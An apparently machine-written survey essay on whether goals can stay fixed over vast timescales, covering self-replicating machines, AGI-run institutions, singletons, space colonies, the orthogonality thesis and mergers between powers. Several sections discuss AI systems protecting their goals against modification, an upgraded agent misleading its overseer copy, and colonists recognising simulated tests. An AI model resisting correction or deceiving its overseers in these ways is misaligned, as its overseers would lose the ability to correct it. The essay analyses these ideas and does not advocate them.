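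Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that a self-replicating machine can evolve only if its designer gives it that ability. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of such machines, wanted their descendants to become more complex. He therefore gave his design the ability to build any machine, and preferred instructions that listed the steps of construction to a blueprint of the finished parts. An error in an early step can change the whole machine, while an error in a late step may change only a detail, so selection can act on changes of many sizes. A designer who wants to prevent evolution can instead use a blueprint, in a machine that can build little besides itself. Drexler concluded that a molecular replicator able to evolve would be a "distinct and challenging goal".

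Perfect instructions do not guarantee perfect copies, though. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also discusses construction errors that pass from one machine to the next without any change in the instructions. For example, a machine that uses its own arm to measure the arms it builds will, if that arm is slightly too long, build more long arms. Similarly, a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can insert a flaw into every program it builds, including the next version of itself, while the source code stays clean. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the book cites, would audit a replicator's design to see whether any likely mutation leads to another working design.

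### Change through learning and redesign

Encryption cannot protect a goal when a machine changes itself, because the machine has the key. It also cannot prevent the unforeseen effects of growth, learning and recombined modules that Bostrom warned about.

How serious this is depends on how the machine stores its goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, consider two possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Its goal might be separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as a formula that scores outcomes. The machine could then learn anything without altering the formula, which error correction would preserve. Or its values might be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, as they seem to be in people. A new experience could then change what it values along with what it knows.

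Majority voting among copies would not correct a change in their goal if they had all had the same experience. Suppose five judges, all copies of one mind that loves music, read the same persuasive essay about the dignity of ceaseless work. If it convinces one, it will probably convince all five.

Small changes can also add up. If every redesign reduces the importance a machine gives to music by 0.1%, and nobody notices, only 37% of the original importance is left after 1,000 redesigns. Random changes in both directions would accumulate more slowly, but nothing would return the machine to its original values.

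An agent could also use self-modification to fix a goal in place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits their own mind so that no evidence can shake their faith. Someone might also choose to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep obeying, so that they would have no wish to undo the change. MacAskill expects that social pressure could lead even moderate people to make such changes, to prove that they will always abhor whatever their community condemns. The changes would also preserve any mistakes in these people's goals.

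### Overseers and saved states

Bostrom suggests a "safety pact". Before an agent upgrades itself, it gives others it trusts the power to undo the upgrade if they believe the agent has changed in a way it would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could give this power, for a limited time, to a copy of itself made just before the upgrade.

The copy starts with exactly the right values, but the upgraded agent may be much more intelligent and able to mislead it. A change in values might also appear only after the time limit. If each version checks only its immediate successor, a loss of 0.1% can get past every overseer in the chain.

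Checking every version against the original keeps changes to the goal from accumulating. MacAskill describes an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its operators store the original AGI in several places and periodically reload it to examine the machines currently in use. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Assadi adds that if a machine's goals have drifted, its operators may be able to reset it to an earlier state.

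The original understands less and less of what it has to judge. Madison would need a long education before he could rule on software patents, and his values might change during it. An institution could educate several copies of the original separately, present the facts to each in a different order, and compare their rulings. If the copies disagreed, the institution would know that the education was affecting the rulings, but not which ruling was faithful to the original values. If they agreed, they might still all have picked up the same bias.

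### Groups of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, took resetting much further. A superorganism here is a group of related uploads that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its engineers save the state of one upload, test copies of it in staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Once they trust its motives, they run as many copies as they need. Each copy works for a short time before they delete it and start a fresh one from the saved state.

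Suppose an upload has a 1% chance of changing its values in a year of experience. Without resets, about 63% of the uploads would have changed after a century. With daily resets, only about 27 in a million would change on any given day, and the engineers would delete those along with the rest that night.

Shulman thinks some people would accept these terms. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. To someone with that view, deletion may seem no worse than forgetting a day. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of death. Uploads that accepted deletion would also have an economic advantage, because an employer could save a worker's mind at its most alert and start every short task from that state. In a market where wages barely paid for computing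 time, that advantage could be enough to drive out uploads that refused.

Competition would then favour a practice that preserves values. Within such a group, natural selection would have little to act on, since copies that changed would leave no successors. But the groups would still compete with one another. Shulman expects some upgrades to raise productivity while also increasing the risk of insanity or changed values, and fierce competition could force every group to adopt them. A singleton could prevent that, and Shulman thinks superorganisms would make one easier to form. Copies of a single trusted mind could staff a whole army and police force, with an officer for each resident if necessary. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

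In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values are so easy to achieve. He reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit into a small file that every part of a large system can use. But the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which may change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Species and human organisations agree on values much more at small scales than at large ones. Relying on short-lived copies of one upload also slows innovation. If one copy learns to design bridges and another to treat patients, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind, and a mind suited to the average task may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

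These drawbacks matter most to a group with rivals. A singleton has none, so it could let its engineers and doctors learn freely and reset only the officials who supervise them. But those officials would have to judge specialists who know much more than they do, so they would face the same problem as an outdated overseer.

### An institution built to last

Finnveden and colleagues combine several of these safeguards into an argument that AGI could make an institution stable for millions and perhaps trillions of years:

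1. Stored minds can preserve values in much more detail than a written text, because people can ask them about situations that the text never mentioned.
2. Error correction protects those minds from small errors, and copies in many places protect them from local disasters.
3. AGIs can do all the work the institution needs, so it never has to rely on a new generation of people with different views.
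4. Tests, comparisons with stored minds and limits on what the AGIs encounter can prevent drift in their goals.
5. If the institution is already dominant, it can watch potential rivals closely enough to prevent a challenge, and can rebuild after natural disasters.

The worst natural disasters would threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block sunlight for years, and machines with other sources of energy could survive that. In a few billion years the Sun will expand and make the Earth uninhabitable, so the institution would have to move into space before then. Finnveden and colleagues see three ultimate limits on its survival: powerful alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable energy, and some disruption of the universe as a whole.

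They argue only that this is feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it. The argument also depends on a solution to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. They think people could probably find one with enough time and effort. The fourth step is the least certain. If the institution can't tell how its AGIs will respond to a new kind of argument, it can keep the argument from them. In the extreme case, it would ban all reasoning that might change anyone's values, which would end progress in philosophy.

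*Weak point in “most important century”* lists the claim that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in its author's own argument. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill defends the more modest idea that events in the near future are reasonably likely to have predictable effects that last about as long as civilisation does. He prefers this framing to "lock-in", a term he finds awkward because rulers who are able to change society but never want to would fix its future just as firmly as rulers who can't. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century. That figure is a personal judgement, since nothing comparable has happened on which to base an estimate.

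One of MacAskill's two reasons to expect less change than in the past is that technology may eventually mature, leaving little to invent. Self-modification could then end. If only 1,000 redesigns remain, and each has a one in a million chance of corrupting the goal, the total risk is about 0.1%. Machines would still learn from new events, but new technology would no longer cause upheavals.

The other reason is what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. But longer terms are not enough by themselves. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every term, its chance of surviving 20 terms, or more than ten million years, is only 12%. If the risk instead halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting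 forever.

### Colonies beyond reach

Distance weakens all of these safeguards. If a colony 50,000 light years away asks the capital for a ruling, the answer takes at least 100,000 years to arrive. MacAskill imagines small, very fast spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. But the instructions help only if the colony still wants to follow them.

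Bostrom considers preserving a goal through copying and self-modification a technical problem. A singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and one law could require them to create only successors with the same desire. The law would require stricter checks as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. The singleton could also postpone colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable.

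A probability that approaches zero is not enough, because it may do so too slowly. Suppose the risk of defection in period n is 1/n, starting with n = 2. The chance that nobody has defected by period N is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/N) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of no defection falls to 1% by period 100 and one in a million by period one million. Defection is therefore certain in the end, even though the risk in any one period becomes tiny.

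If the risk is 1/n² instead, each factor splits in two:

1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n

The left-hand parts multiply to 1/N, as before, and the right-hand parts to (N + 1)/2. The chance of no defection by period N is therefore (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches one half. In general, as long as no single period makes defection certain, the colonies have some chance of staying loyal forever if the risks across all periods add up to a finite number, and none otherwise. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, while the sum of 1/n² from n = 2 is about 0.64.

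| Risk in period n | No defection by period 100 | By period one million | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | Almost zero | Zero |
| 1/n | 1% | 0.0001% | Zero |
| 1/n² | 50.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Always one in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99% | Zero |

The last row shows that a goal could last a very long time even if it could not last forever. If each period is a million years, a million periods is a trillion years. A singleton that ran out of energy by then would not need the risk to keep falling.

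Under the 1/n² rule, most of the danger comes early, which supports Bostrom's suggestion of waiting. If the singleton launches its first colony only when its checks reach the standard of period 100, the chance of permanent loyalty rises from 50% to 99%. Under the 1/n rule, waiting delays failure but does not prevent it.

These calculations treat the colonies as one unit with a single risk. If each colony has an independent risk, more colonies mean more chances of defection. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of the time elapsed, so suppose there are n³ colonies in period n. With a risk of 1/n² each, an average of n colonies would defect in period n. Even 1/n⁴ is too high, because the total risk in period n is then 1/n and some colony is certain to defect eventually. With 1/n⁵ the total is 1/n², and the chance that no colony ever defects is about 52%.

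A single defection would not necessarily ruin the project. If defectors' descendants also defect but multiply no faster than loyal colonists, then under the 1/n² rule about half of all colonies remain loyal on average, although the number of defectors grows without limit. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill thinks they may be, loyal colonies could keep their territory, but nobody could retake the colonies that defected. If defectors spread faster, they would gradually outnumber the loyal colonies, like the locusts in Carlsmith's example.

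Such low risks would also be hard to verify. If a million colonists were tested and none defected, the singleton could be 95% confident only that the risk is below about three in a million. Under the 1/n⁵ rule, the risk in period 1,000 has to be one in a million billion, and confirming that would take about three million billion tests without a defection. The singleton would have to rely on proofs about how its colonists' minds work, or on simulated tests, which a colonist might recognise, as Ofria's programs did. If all colonists share one design, a flaw the tests miss could make them all defect.

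### The same goal in new concepts

When a machine's concepts change, it may become unclear whether its goal has changed too. People valued jade long before chemists discovered in the nineteenth century that the word covered two different minerals. Someone whose goal was to preserve jade would then have had to decide whether to preserve one mineral or both, and the original goal did not determine which.

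A singleton that protects conscious minds could face a similar choice with much more at stake. Suppose scientists find that what people call consciousness consists of two properties that always occur together in human brains but can occur separately in machines. One colony decides to protect machines with the first property, and another decides to protect those with the second. Each believes the other has abandoned the goal, even though both have stored the same text without error.

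Consulting the founders' stored minds would help only if they had an answer. Before they learn about the discovery, they can't understand the question, and afterwards their answer may depend on how someone explains it. Bostrom suggests comparing safety pacts with dispositional theories of value, which define what is valuable by what people would be disposed to value under suitable conditions. On such a theory, a colony interprets the goal correctly if the founders would endorse its interpretation after learning the facts and reflecting on them. But this works only if the founders would reach the same conclusion whatever order they learned the facts in. Otherwise, someone has to choose the conditions for their reflection, and that choice partly determines the goal.

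MacAskill says the values that might persist include some that contain a recipe for their own revision. He also suggests that the American founders may turn out to have preserved some of their values for an extremely long time, in a modified but recognisable form. Their constitution protected liberty but also tolerated slavery. Whether abolition fulfilled the founders' goal or replaced part of it depends on how broadly one describes the goal. A goal can survive enormous changes in what people do if it is described broadly, but if it is described narrowly it may not survive even a correction that the people who held it would have welcomed.

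A machine could also keep the wording of its goal but be wrong about how to achieve it. Suppose the goal is to create as much happiness as possible, and an AI proposes a new design for minds that are supposed to be twice as happy for the same energy. Its argument contains a subtle mistake, and the minds would feel nothing. The singleton could guard against this by fixing one design for happy minds forever, but that design might be flawed too. It could instead have many machines review the argument separately, which would help if they reasoned in different ways. But if they all shared the weakness that made the argument convincing, they would all approve it and replace the happy minds with ones that feel nothing.

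## Whether universal cooperation could make any goal permanent

If several independent powers existed, one of them could make that mistake while the others kept their happy minds. There would be no others under universal cooperation, Tyler's term for a state in which all agents act as parts of one system and no longer compete to reproduce. Such a system would not die of old age, and no competitor could displace it if it had the wrong goal, so its goal might last as long as the system did.

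### Tyler's argument and what others add

The biologist Richard Dawkins has remarked that humans can rebel against their selfish genes, and already do so in a small way when they use contraception. In *One Big Organism*, Tyler answers that people who opt out of evolution one at a time leave a world without people like themselves. Tyler argues that selection ends only if competition ends, which could happen if all living things merged, or if one very successful organism cloned itself, wiped out its main competitors and used gene sequencing to eliminate every mutant at birth.

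Tyler supplies only part of the argument that such a system could make any goal permanent. Written out in full, with the source of each step, the argument is:

1. Natural selection acts only where variants compete (Tyler).
2. A single undying system that fills its world has no competitors (Tyler).
3. Natural selection therefore no longer limits what the system can pursue (Tyler).
4. The system keeps changing itself, but only in ways that serve its present goal (Tyler says that it would direct its own changes, and the theory of rational agents adds that its goal would guide them).
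5. It protects that goal from change (the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro).
6. Almost any goal could be the one it has (Bostrom and the philosopher Stuart Armstrong).
7. An arbitrary goal could therefore last as long as the system does.

Tyler claims less than this in *Self-Directed Evolution*, saying only that a single agent in charge of evolution "could conceivably select other goals" than reproduction. The word "select" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent protects its goal, because an agent judges other goals by the one it already has. A winning agent that wants music will choose to keep wanting music. The end of competition would therefore preserve whatever the agent wanted at that moment.

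### Possible, likely and open to choice

Calling a goal "arbitrary" can mean that it is possible, that it is as likely as any other, or that someone can choose it. In a fair lottery, every ticket has the same chance of winning, and nobody can choose the winner. If the organiser rigs the draw, any ticket could still win, but the organiser chooses which one.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a machine a particular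 goal, even for someone who knows how to make it intelligent.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis, which is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to look up, would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong excludes such cases. For any other goal to be impossible, a human society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive would have to fail to build an intelligent agent with that goal. Every method of training and every course of evolution would also have to fail to produce one, and the society could not even pursue the goal itself. This is hard to believe of a goal like counting sand, since people threatened with destruction unless they counted it would surely manage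 to.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. A much simpler machine could ask it which action would best serve some goal, and the pair would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong also argues that many linked AIs could form a superorganism with any goal, even if, as some people think, every mind above a certain level of intelligence must arrive at the same values, because each AI could be below that level. Tyler's merged system might be such a superorganism, so it could have a strange goal even if no single highly intelligent mind could.

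These arguments make a strong case that almost any goal is possible, but they do not show that the goal would last. Armstrong deliberately leaves aside how goals change over time, so a machine that had a goal for only an instant would still satisfy the thesis.

They also don't show which goals are likely, or who could choose one. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first advanced AI, and that team's methods and aims would probably cover a small part of the range of possible goals. Tyler doubts that anyone could prevent a single governing body from forming, but thinks democracy might influence how it is run. If anyone can choose the permanent goal, it will be the people or machines with influence before the union is complete.

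### Why the winner would protect its goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. A machine whose goal is to make music, for example, could foresee that it would make less music after an upgrade that changed its goal to silence, so its current goal would give it a reason to reject the upgrade. Bostrom considers this motive in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a program can abandon its hardware without harming its goal if a copy with the same goal carries on.

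But the copies might not fully trust one another. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a system with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. Every part of a merged system could have this reason to put its own survival slightly ahead of the others'.

Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might still change its final goal. It might want to earn potential partners' trust, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake and letting others verify the change. If others care what it wants, it might change its goal to please or frustrate them. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, it might drop part of a complicated goal to use less storage.

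For example, suppose that one clause of an agent's goal covers what to do about alien poets, and that the agent could instead use the memory storing it to produce one more hour of music a year. The clause has a one in a billion chance of mattering in any year, and if it did, it would be worth a million hours of music. On average, it is worth only a thousandth of an hour a year, so the agent deletes it. An agent that carefully protects its goal could still lose the parts that concern very rare events.

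A winner that was certain it was alone would have fewer reasons to change its goal than any agent before it, because there would be no other agents whose trust or preferences mattered. Goals would be easiest to change while the union was forming and hardest afterwards.

### Whether natural selection refutes the orthogonality thesis

Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that goals cannot vary freely, because every agent has one ultimate goal, to exist. Agents that are good at existing will survive and take the others' hardware. A machine that divides its effort between gaining power and making paperclips should eventually lose to one that only gains power.

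Several readers replied that selection takes many rounds. A newly built machine has not been through any, so it could have any goal. If it has a head start, it can protect its values and destroy its competitors while they are still weak, and there may never be another round. A paperclip maker that understands its situation will also try to survive, because it can't make paperclips otherwise, so it will behave much like a machine that values existence for its own sake.

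Berglas also conflates what makes an agent spread with what it wants. Selection produced people, yet some people choose celibacy or die for strangers. Berglas responds that such behaviour is rare. But if even a few people have goals other than existence, then selection can produce agents with such goals, and the question is how long those goals last under competition.

Berglas partly agrees with Tyler about universal cooperation. He accepts that natural selection would no longer apply to a single AI without competitors, but he doubts that this state would be stable, because any part that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. The two therefore disagree about whether such an AI could control the selection among its own parts.

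*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a more careful essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification are likely to produce a lasting one. As such a machine's understanding of physics improves, it has to keep translating that understanding back into the human idea of a paperclip. This takes computing power, so the machine may lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake.

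The size of this handicap matters only if the paperclip maker has rivals. If it has none, the only effect is that it makes slightly fewer paperclips than it could. The essay admits that a singleton with a simple goal is the crux, but replies that it would still have to watch for threats, repair itself and police its descendants, so it would need to keep thinking. Those tasks are a good reason for the singleton to remain intelligent, but not for it to give up its goal of making paperclips.

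It is also unclear whether selection would favour intelligence. A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without much of it, and that many small, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. According to the essay, part of its argument would be weakened if more capable models kept the exact targets of their training even as their concepts changed.

### A winner shaped by selection

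Competition might end once one system had won, but by then it would have influenced which goals were common. Tyler guesses that the winning system would have much the same aims as the evolved systems before it, and would use its resources to expand rapidly and secure its own survival.

When competition ends therefore affects which goal is likely to become permanent. Suppose again that there is one A for every 1,000 Bs at the start, and that the goal of one machine, chosen at random when competition ends, becomes permanent. If competition ends immediately, the chance that this machine is an A is 0.1%. The chance is 50% if competition ends after 756 periods, and 99.9% if it ends after 1,513. B's love of music could become permanent in all three cases, but it goes from almost certain to very unlikely to do so.

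A winner could expand without having kept an evolved desire to expand, though. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal would give a singleton a reason to gather resources without limit. Once it can build self-replicating probes, one successful launch would be enough to settle much of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check that it had 32, if it had no better use for them.

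Tyler sees no obvious motive for self-improvement once the race is over, whereas Bostrom expects a singleton to perfect its technology because better technology serves nearly every goal. Bostrom's argument is stronger while there is still something to gain. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a singleton that fears it may break up and so avoids inventing weapons that would make a break-up worse.

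As with Shulman's patient probes, it might take a very long time to find out what such a winner wanted, because one that valued music and one that valued expansion for its own sake could act the same way until there was nowhere left to settle.

### A merger by bargaining

Several goals might survive in a merger. Armstrong notes that a single agent could combine the goals of several others if they had some way to negotiate and balance those goals. Suppose East holds 70% of all resources and wants as many machines as possible, while West holds 30% and wants as much music as possible. If they fought, East would have a 70% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. On average, East would end up with 56% of the original resources and West with 24%. Both would do better to merge and spend 70% on machines and 30% on music.

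Much depends on how they write the combined goal. Let g be the share of resources spent on machines and m the share spent on music, so that g + m = 1. The obvious formula is a weighted sum:

0.7 × g + 0.3 × m

But a system that maximises this sum spends everything on machines, because every unit of resources counts for 0.7 there and only 0.3 in music. West would get nothing, so it would refuse to sign. A weighted product avoids the problem:

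g^0.7 × m^0.3

This is zero if either side gets nothing. It equals 0.50 for an even split and 0.47 if machines get 90%, and it peaks at 0.54 if they get 70%.

The weighted sum can also produce a compromise if extra resources are worth less to a side the more it already has. If the value of a share is its square root, for example, the sum is highest when machines get about 84% and music 16%. The two sides would hardly need to compromise if they wanted different resources. If West cared only about music on Earth and East only about machines around other stars, each could have nearly everything it wanted.

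East has more weight because it has more power, which it may have gained through earlier competition. If East has been growing by 10% a period and West by 9%, they were equal about 93 periods ago, and a merger then would have given music half of everything. A merger after another 93 periods would give it only 16%. West therefore has a reason to merge early, while East has a reason to wait.

A series of mergers would dilute minority values without necessarily eliminating them. If friendship counted for a tenth of West's goal, it would count for 3% of the merged one. In a war, it might have disappeared. It survives the merger only because West had something to bargain with, so a value whose holders had no power would get no weight in the merged goal.

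East could still break the agreement once West had given up its independence. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals transparently could enforce such deals. East and West would both come to want the 70/30 division for its own sake, and each would check that the other had really changed. The permanent goal would then be one that neither side had before the merger and neither would have chosen on its own.

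### Cooperation without a shared goal

East and West could also cooperate while keeping their separate goals, as a shopkeeper and a customer do. They might sign a treaty to stop competing for territory, with inspectors strong enough to enforce it. But each side would protect its own goal and accept the treaty only as a means to it. If East found a safe way to get 80% instead of 70%, East would take it. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals is no reason to expect the treaty itself to last.

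Tyler expects a much closer union. Conflicts within it would die down, and the state would "obliterate individual liberty" and make people its slaves, much as worker ants serve a colony. Such a union could act more like a single agent, but it might do so by ignoring what most of its members wanted.

A union whose parts evolve together does not necessarily have one mind. Shi (2026) makes this distinction for combinations of humans and AI in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. Such a combination might have some properties of an evolutionary individual, a unit on which selection acts as a whole, but still need further organisation to become a cognitive individual.

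A union might even have a goal that none of its members shares. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a union's economy returned to rapid growth after every crisis, growth would be the union's goal by this test, even if all its members preferred more rest. Such a goal could last a very long time without anyone having chosen it.

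### Unions that break up

Not every union would last, but Tyler expects that if one dissolved, another would probably form, and that a stable one would eventually arise. This process favours goals that help a union persist, although no union has to reproduce or defeat another.

Suppose that 99 out of every 100 unions give their members a lot of freedom and break up after 1,000 years on average. The remaining one suppresses all dissent and lasts a million years on average. If a new union forms as soon as the old one breaks up, repressive unions rule about 91% of the time. If repressive unions never broke up, there would be a 50% chance that one had formed by the 69th union and a 99% chance by the 459th.

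This affects which goals are likely in a similar way to natural selection, but it is not natural selection in the sense used so far, because a union leaves no descendants and the next one need not resemble it. A goal that requires freedom may be possible for a union and still be rare among unions that last.

A similar process could happen inside one agent. A reader of Berglas's essay remarked that if an AI does not guard its values, they will drift until they include a drive to guard them. Another reader answered that survival may require constant adaptation, in which case no precise set of values would last.

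The effect would be weak if there were few attempts. If the first union happened to be permanent, its goal would not have had to outlast any earlier ones. And if a break-up led to a war that killed everyone, there would be no second attempt.

### Rivals from outside

Tyler says the winner could do as it liked only while it was fairly confident it was alone. Suppose it believes there is a 1% chance that a hostile civilisation will eventually arrive and take everything. If an adequate defence takes 0.5% of its resources, the defence is worth building, because without it the winner would lose 1% on average. If the defence takes 20%, a winner that mainly wants music does better to accept the risk. A winner that values its own survival above all else would build the defence in both cases, so it would be more likely to last if a rival did arrive.

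If two winners actually met, they would bring back the competition between variants that universal cooperation was supposed to remove. Each might have been free to pursue any goal at home, but a winner that had spent its resources on expansion and weapons would have an advantage over one that had spent them on music.

Bostrom warns that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates a superintelligence's reasons in ways nobody fully understands. The superintelligence might also suspect that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and it could not rule that out by searching the sky.

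### Goals that end their holder

A goal can also fail to last because the agent achieves it. An agent that wants to complete one task and then switch itself off will do so. A singleton that wants to replace itself with a thousand independent societies will end universal cooperation. Either could have full control of its world, but its goal could not be locked in, because no agent would remain to enforce it.

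Making paperclips might be such a goal. One of Berglas's critics imagined a machine that had turned all the matter within reach into paperclips, except its own hardware, and asked what it would do next. If it converts itself too, there will be a few more paperclips but nothing to protect them. If its goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist for as long as possible, it has a reason to stay and guard them. A small difference in how its designers wrote the goal could therefore determine whether the machine keeps existing.

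Goals that require permanent change are harder to classify. Suppose a singleton wants its culture never to repeat itself. It could preserve this goal for a very long time while everything it did kept changing. But if it also forbade repetition in its own goals, it would eventually have to abandon this one.

### Whether a system evolves if it never reproduces

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes AI systems that influence human evolution without reproducing, and calls this "persistence without descent". Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate from one version to the next. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance and considers it non-Darwinian.

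The Price equation leads to the same conclusion about Tyler's winner. In a population of one, the individual's fitness equals the average, so the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures selection, is zero. The second term reduces to Δz, the change the system makes in itself. The winner can change by any amount, and in a broad sense it evolves, but not by natural selection.

Selection could return in the winner's experiments. Tyler expects trial and error to continue, mostly in simulation, without death or damage to sentient agents. The winner might simulate a million designs for a new brain and adopt the best one. This would be breeding, with the winner's present goal determining the fitness criterion. If the criterion were wrong, nothing outside the winner could correct it, because no better-adapted lineages would exist to outgrow the winner, unlike in Lo and Zhao's model.

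### Major transitions as a precedent

Tyler expects universal cooperation mainly because cooperative systems in nature have grown larger and larger. The major transitions, such as from single cells to animals and from solitary insects to colonies, do show that former competitors can become parts of a whole and largely stop reproducing for themselves.

But each transition produced many new individuals of the same kind. Animals compete with other animals and ant colonies with other colonies, so selection continued at a higher level. No known transition has produced a single individual that filled its world and never reproduced. Tyler also points out that cooperative systems do very well in competition. This helps explain why they spread while they have less cooperative rivals, but that advantage would not keep a system united once it had no rivals left.

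*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes a scenario closer to Tyler's, in which a global AI is spread across human institutions and acts as one system. It cannot reproduce by itself, but it changes its own code in response to its surroundings. Competitive, economic or ecological pressures could help produce it without anyone designing the whole. In the extreme case, the AI would coordinate human behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would provide bodies, energy and reproduction.

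Rainey and Hochberg's main analogy is the complex cell, which began when two different kinds of microbe joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the two microbes had reproduced independently before they joined, whereas people make AI.

Rainey (2026) distinguishes three ways humans and AI might combine. First, a global AI that does not reproduce could change which people have the most children, but only people would reproduce, so the combination would not be a full evolutionary individual. Second, AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. Third, children might inherit AI from their parents. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests this would require only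 copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

Of the three cases, only the global AI resembles universal cooperation, and it is the only one that Rainey does not count as a complete transition. In the other two, many combinations of people and machines would compete. Rainey suggests that businesses might develop similarly. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new workers and run a similar company. Markets could then select among families of companies. The workers in each would be more closely united than before, but the world would be no less competitive.

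Rainey also warns that the species that begins a transition may not control the result. The ancestor of the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Humans could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a system that began as their own tool, and the system's goal might then have little to do with what they wanted. Hochberg is less worried, and says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. A permanent goal needs stability, but a stable organisation can be good or bad for its parts.

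All of this is speculative. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey's paper explains how to recognise such a transition but does not predict one. The article in Open Forum adds that present trends in AI have parallels in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition.

The reverse also happens in biology, when part of one individual becomes a separate line of descent. Rainey describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another. Each began with the cells of a single animal, escaped the controls that had kept them cooperating, and went on evolving in new hosts. A part of Tyler's winner would have no other hosts to infect, but if it became able to live independently, the winner would have a competitor again.
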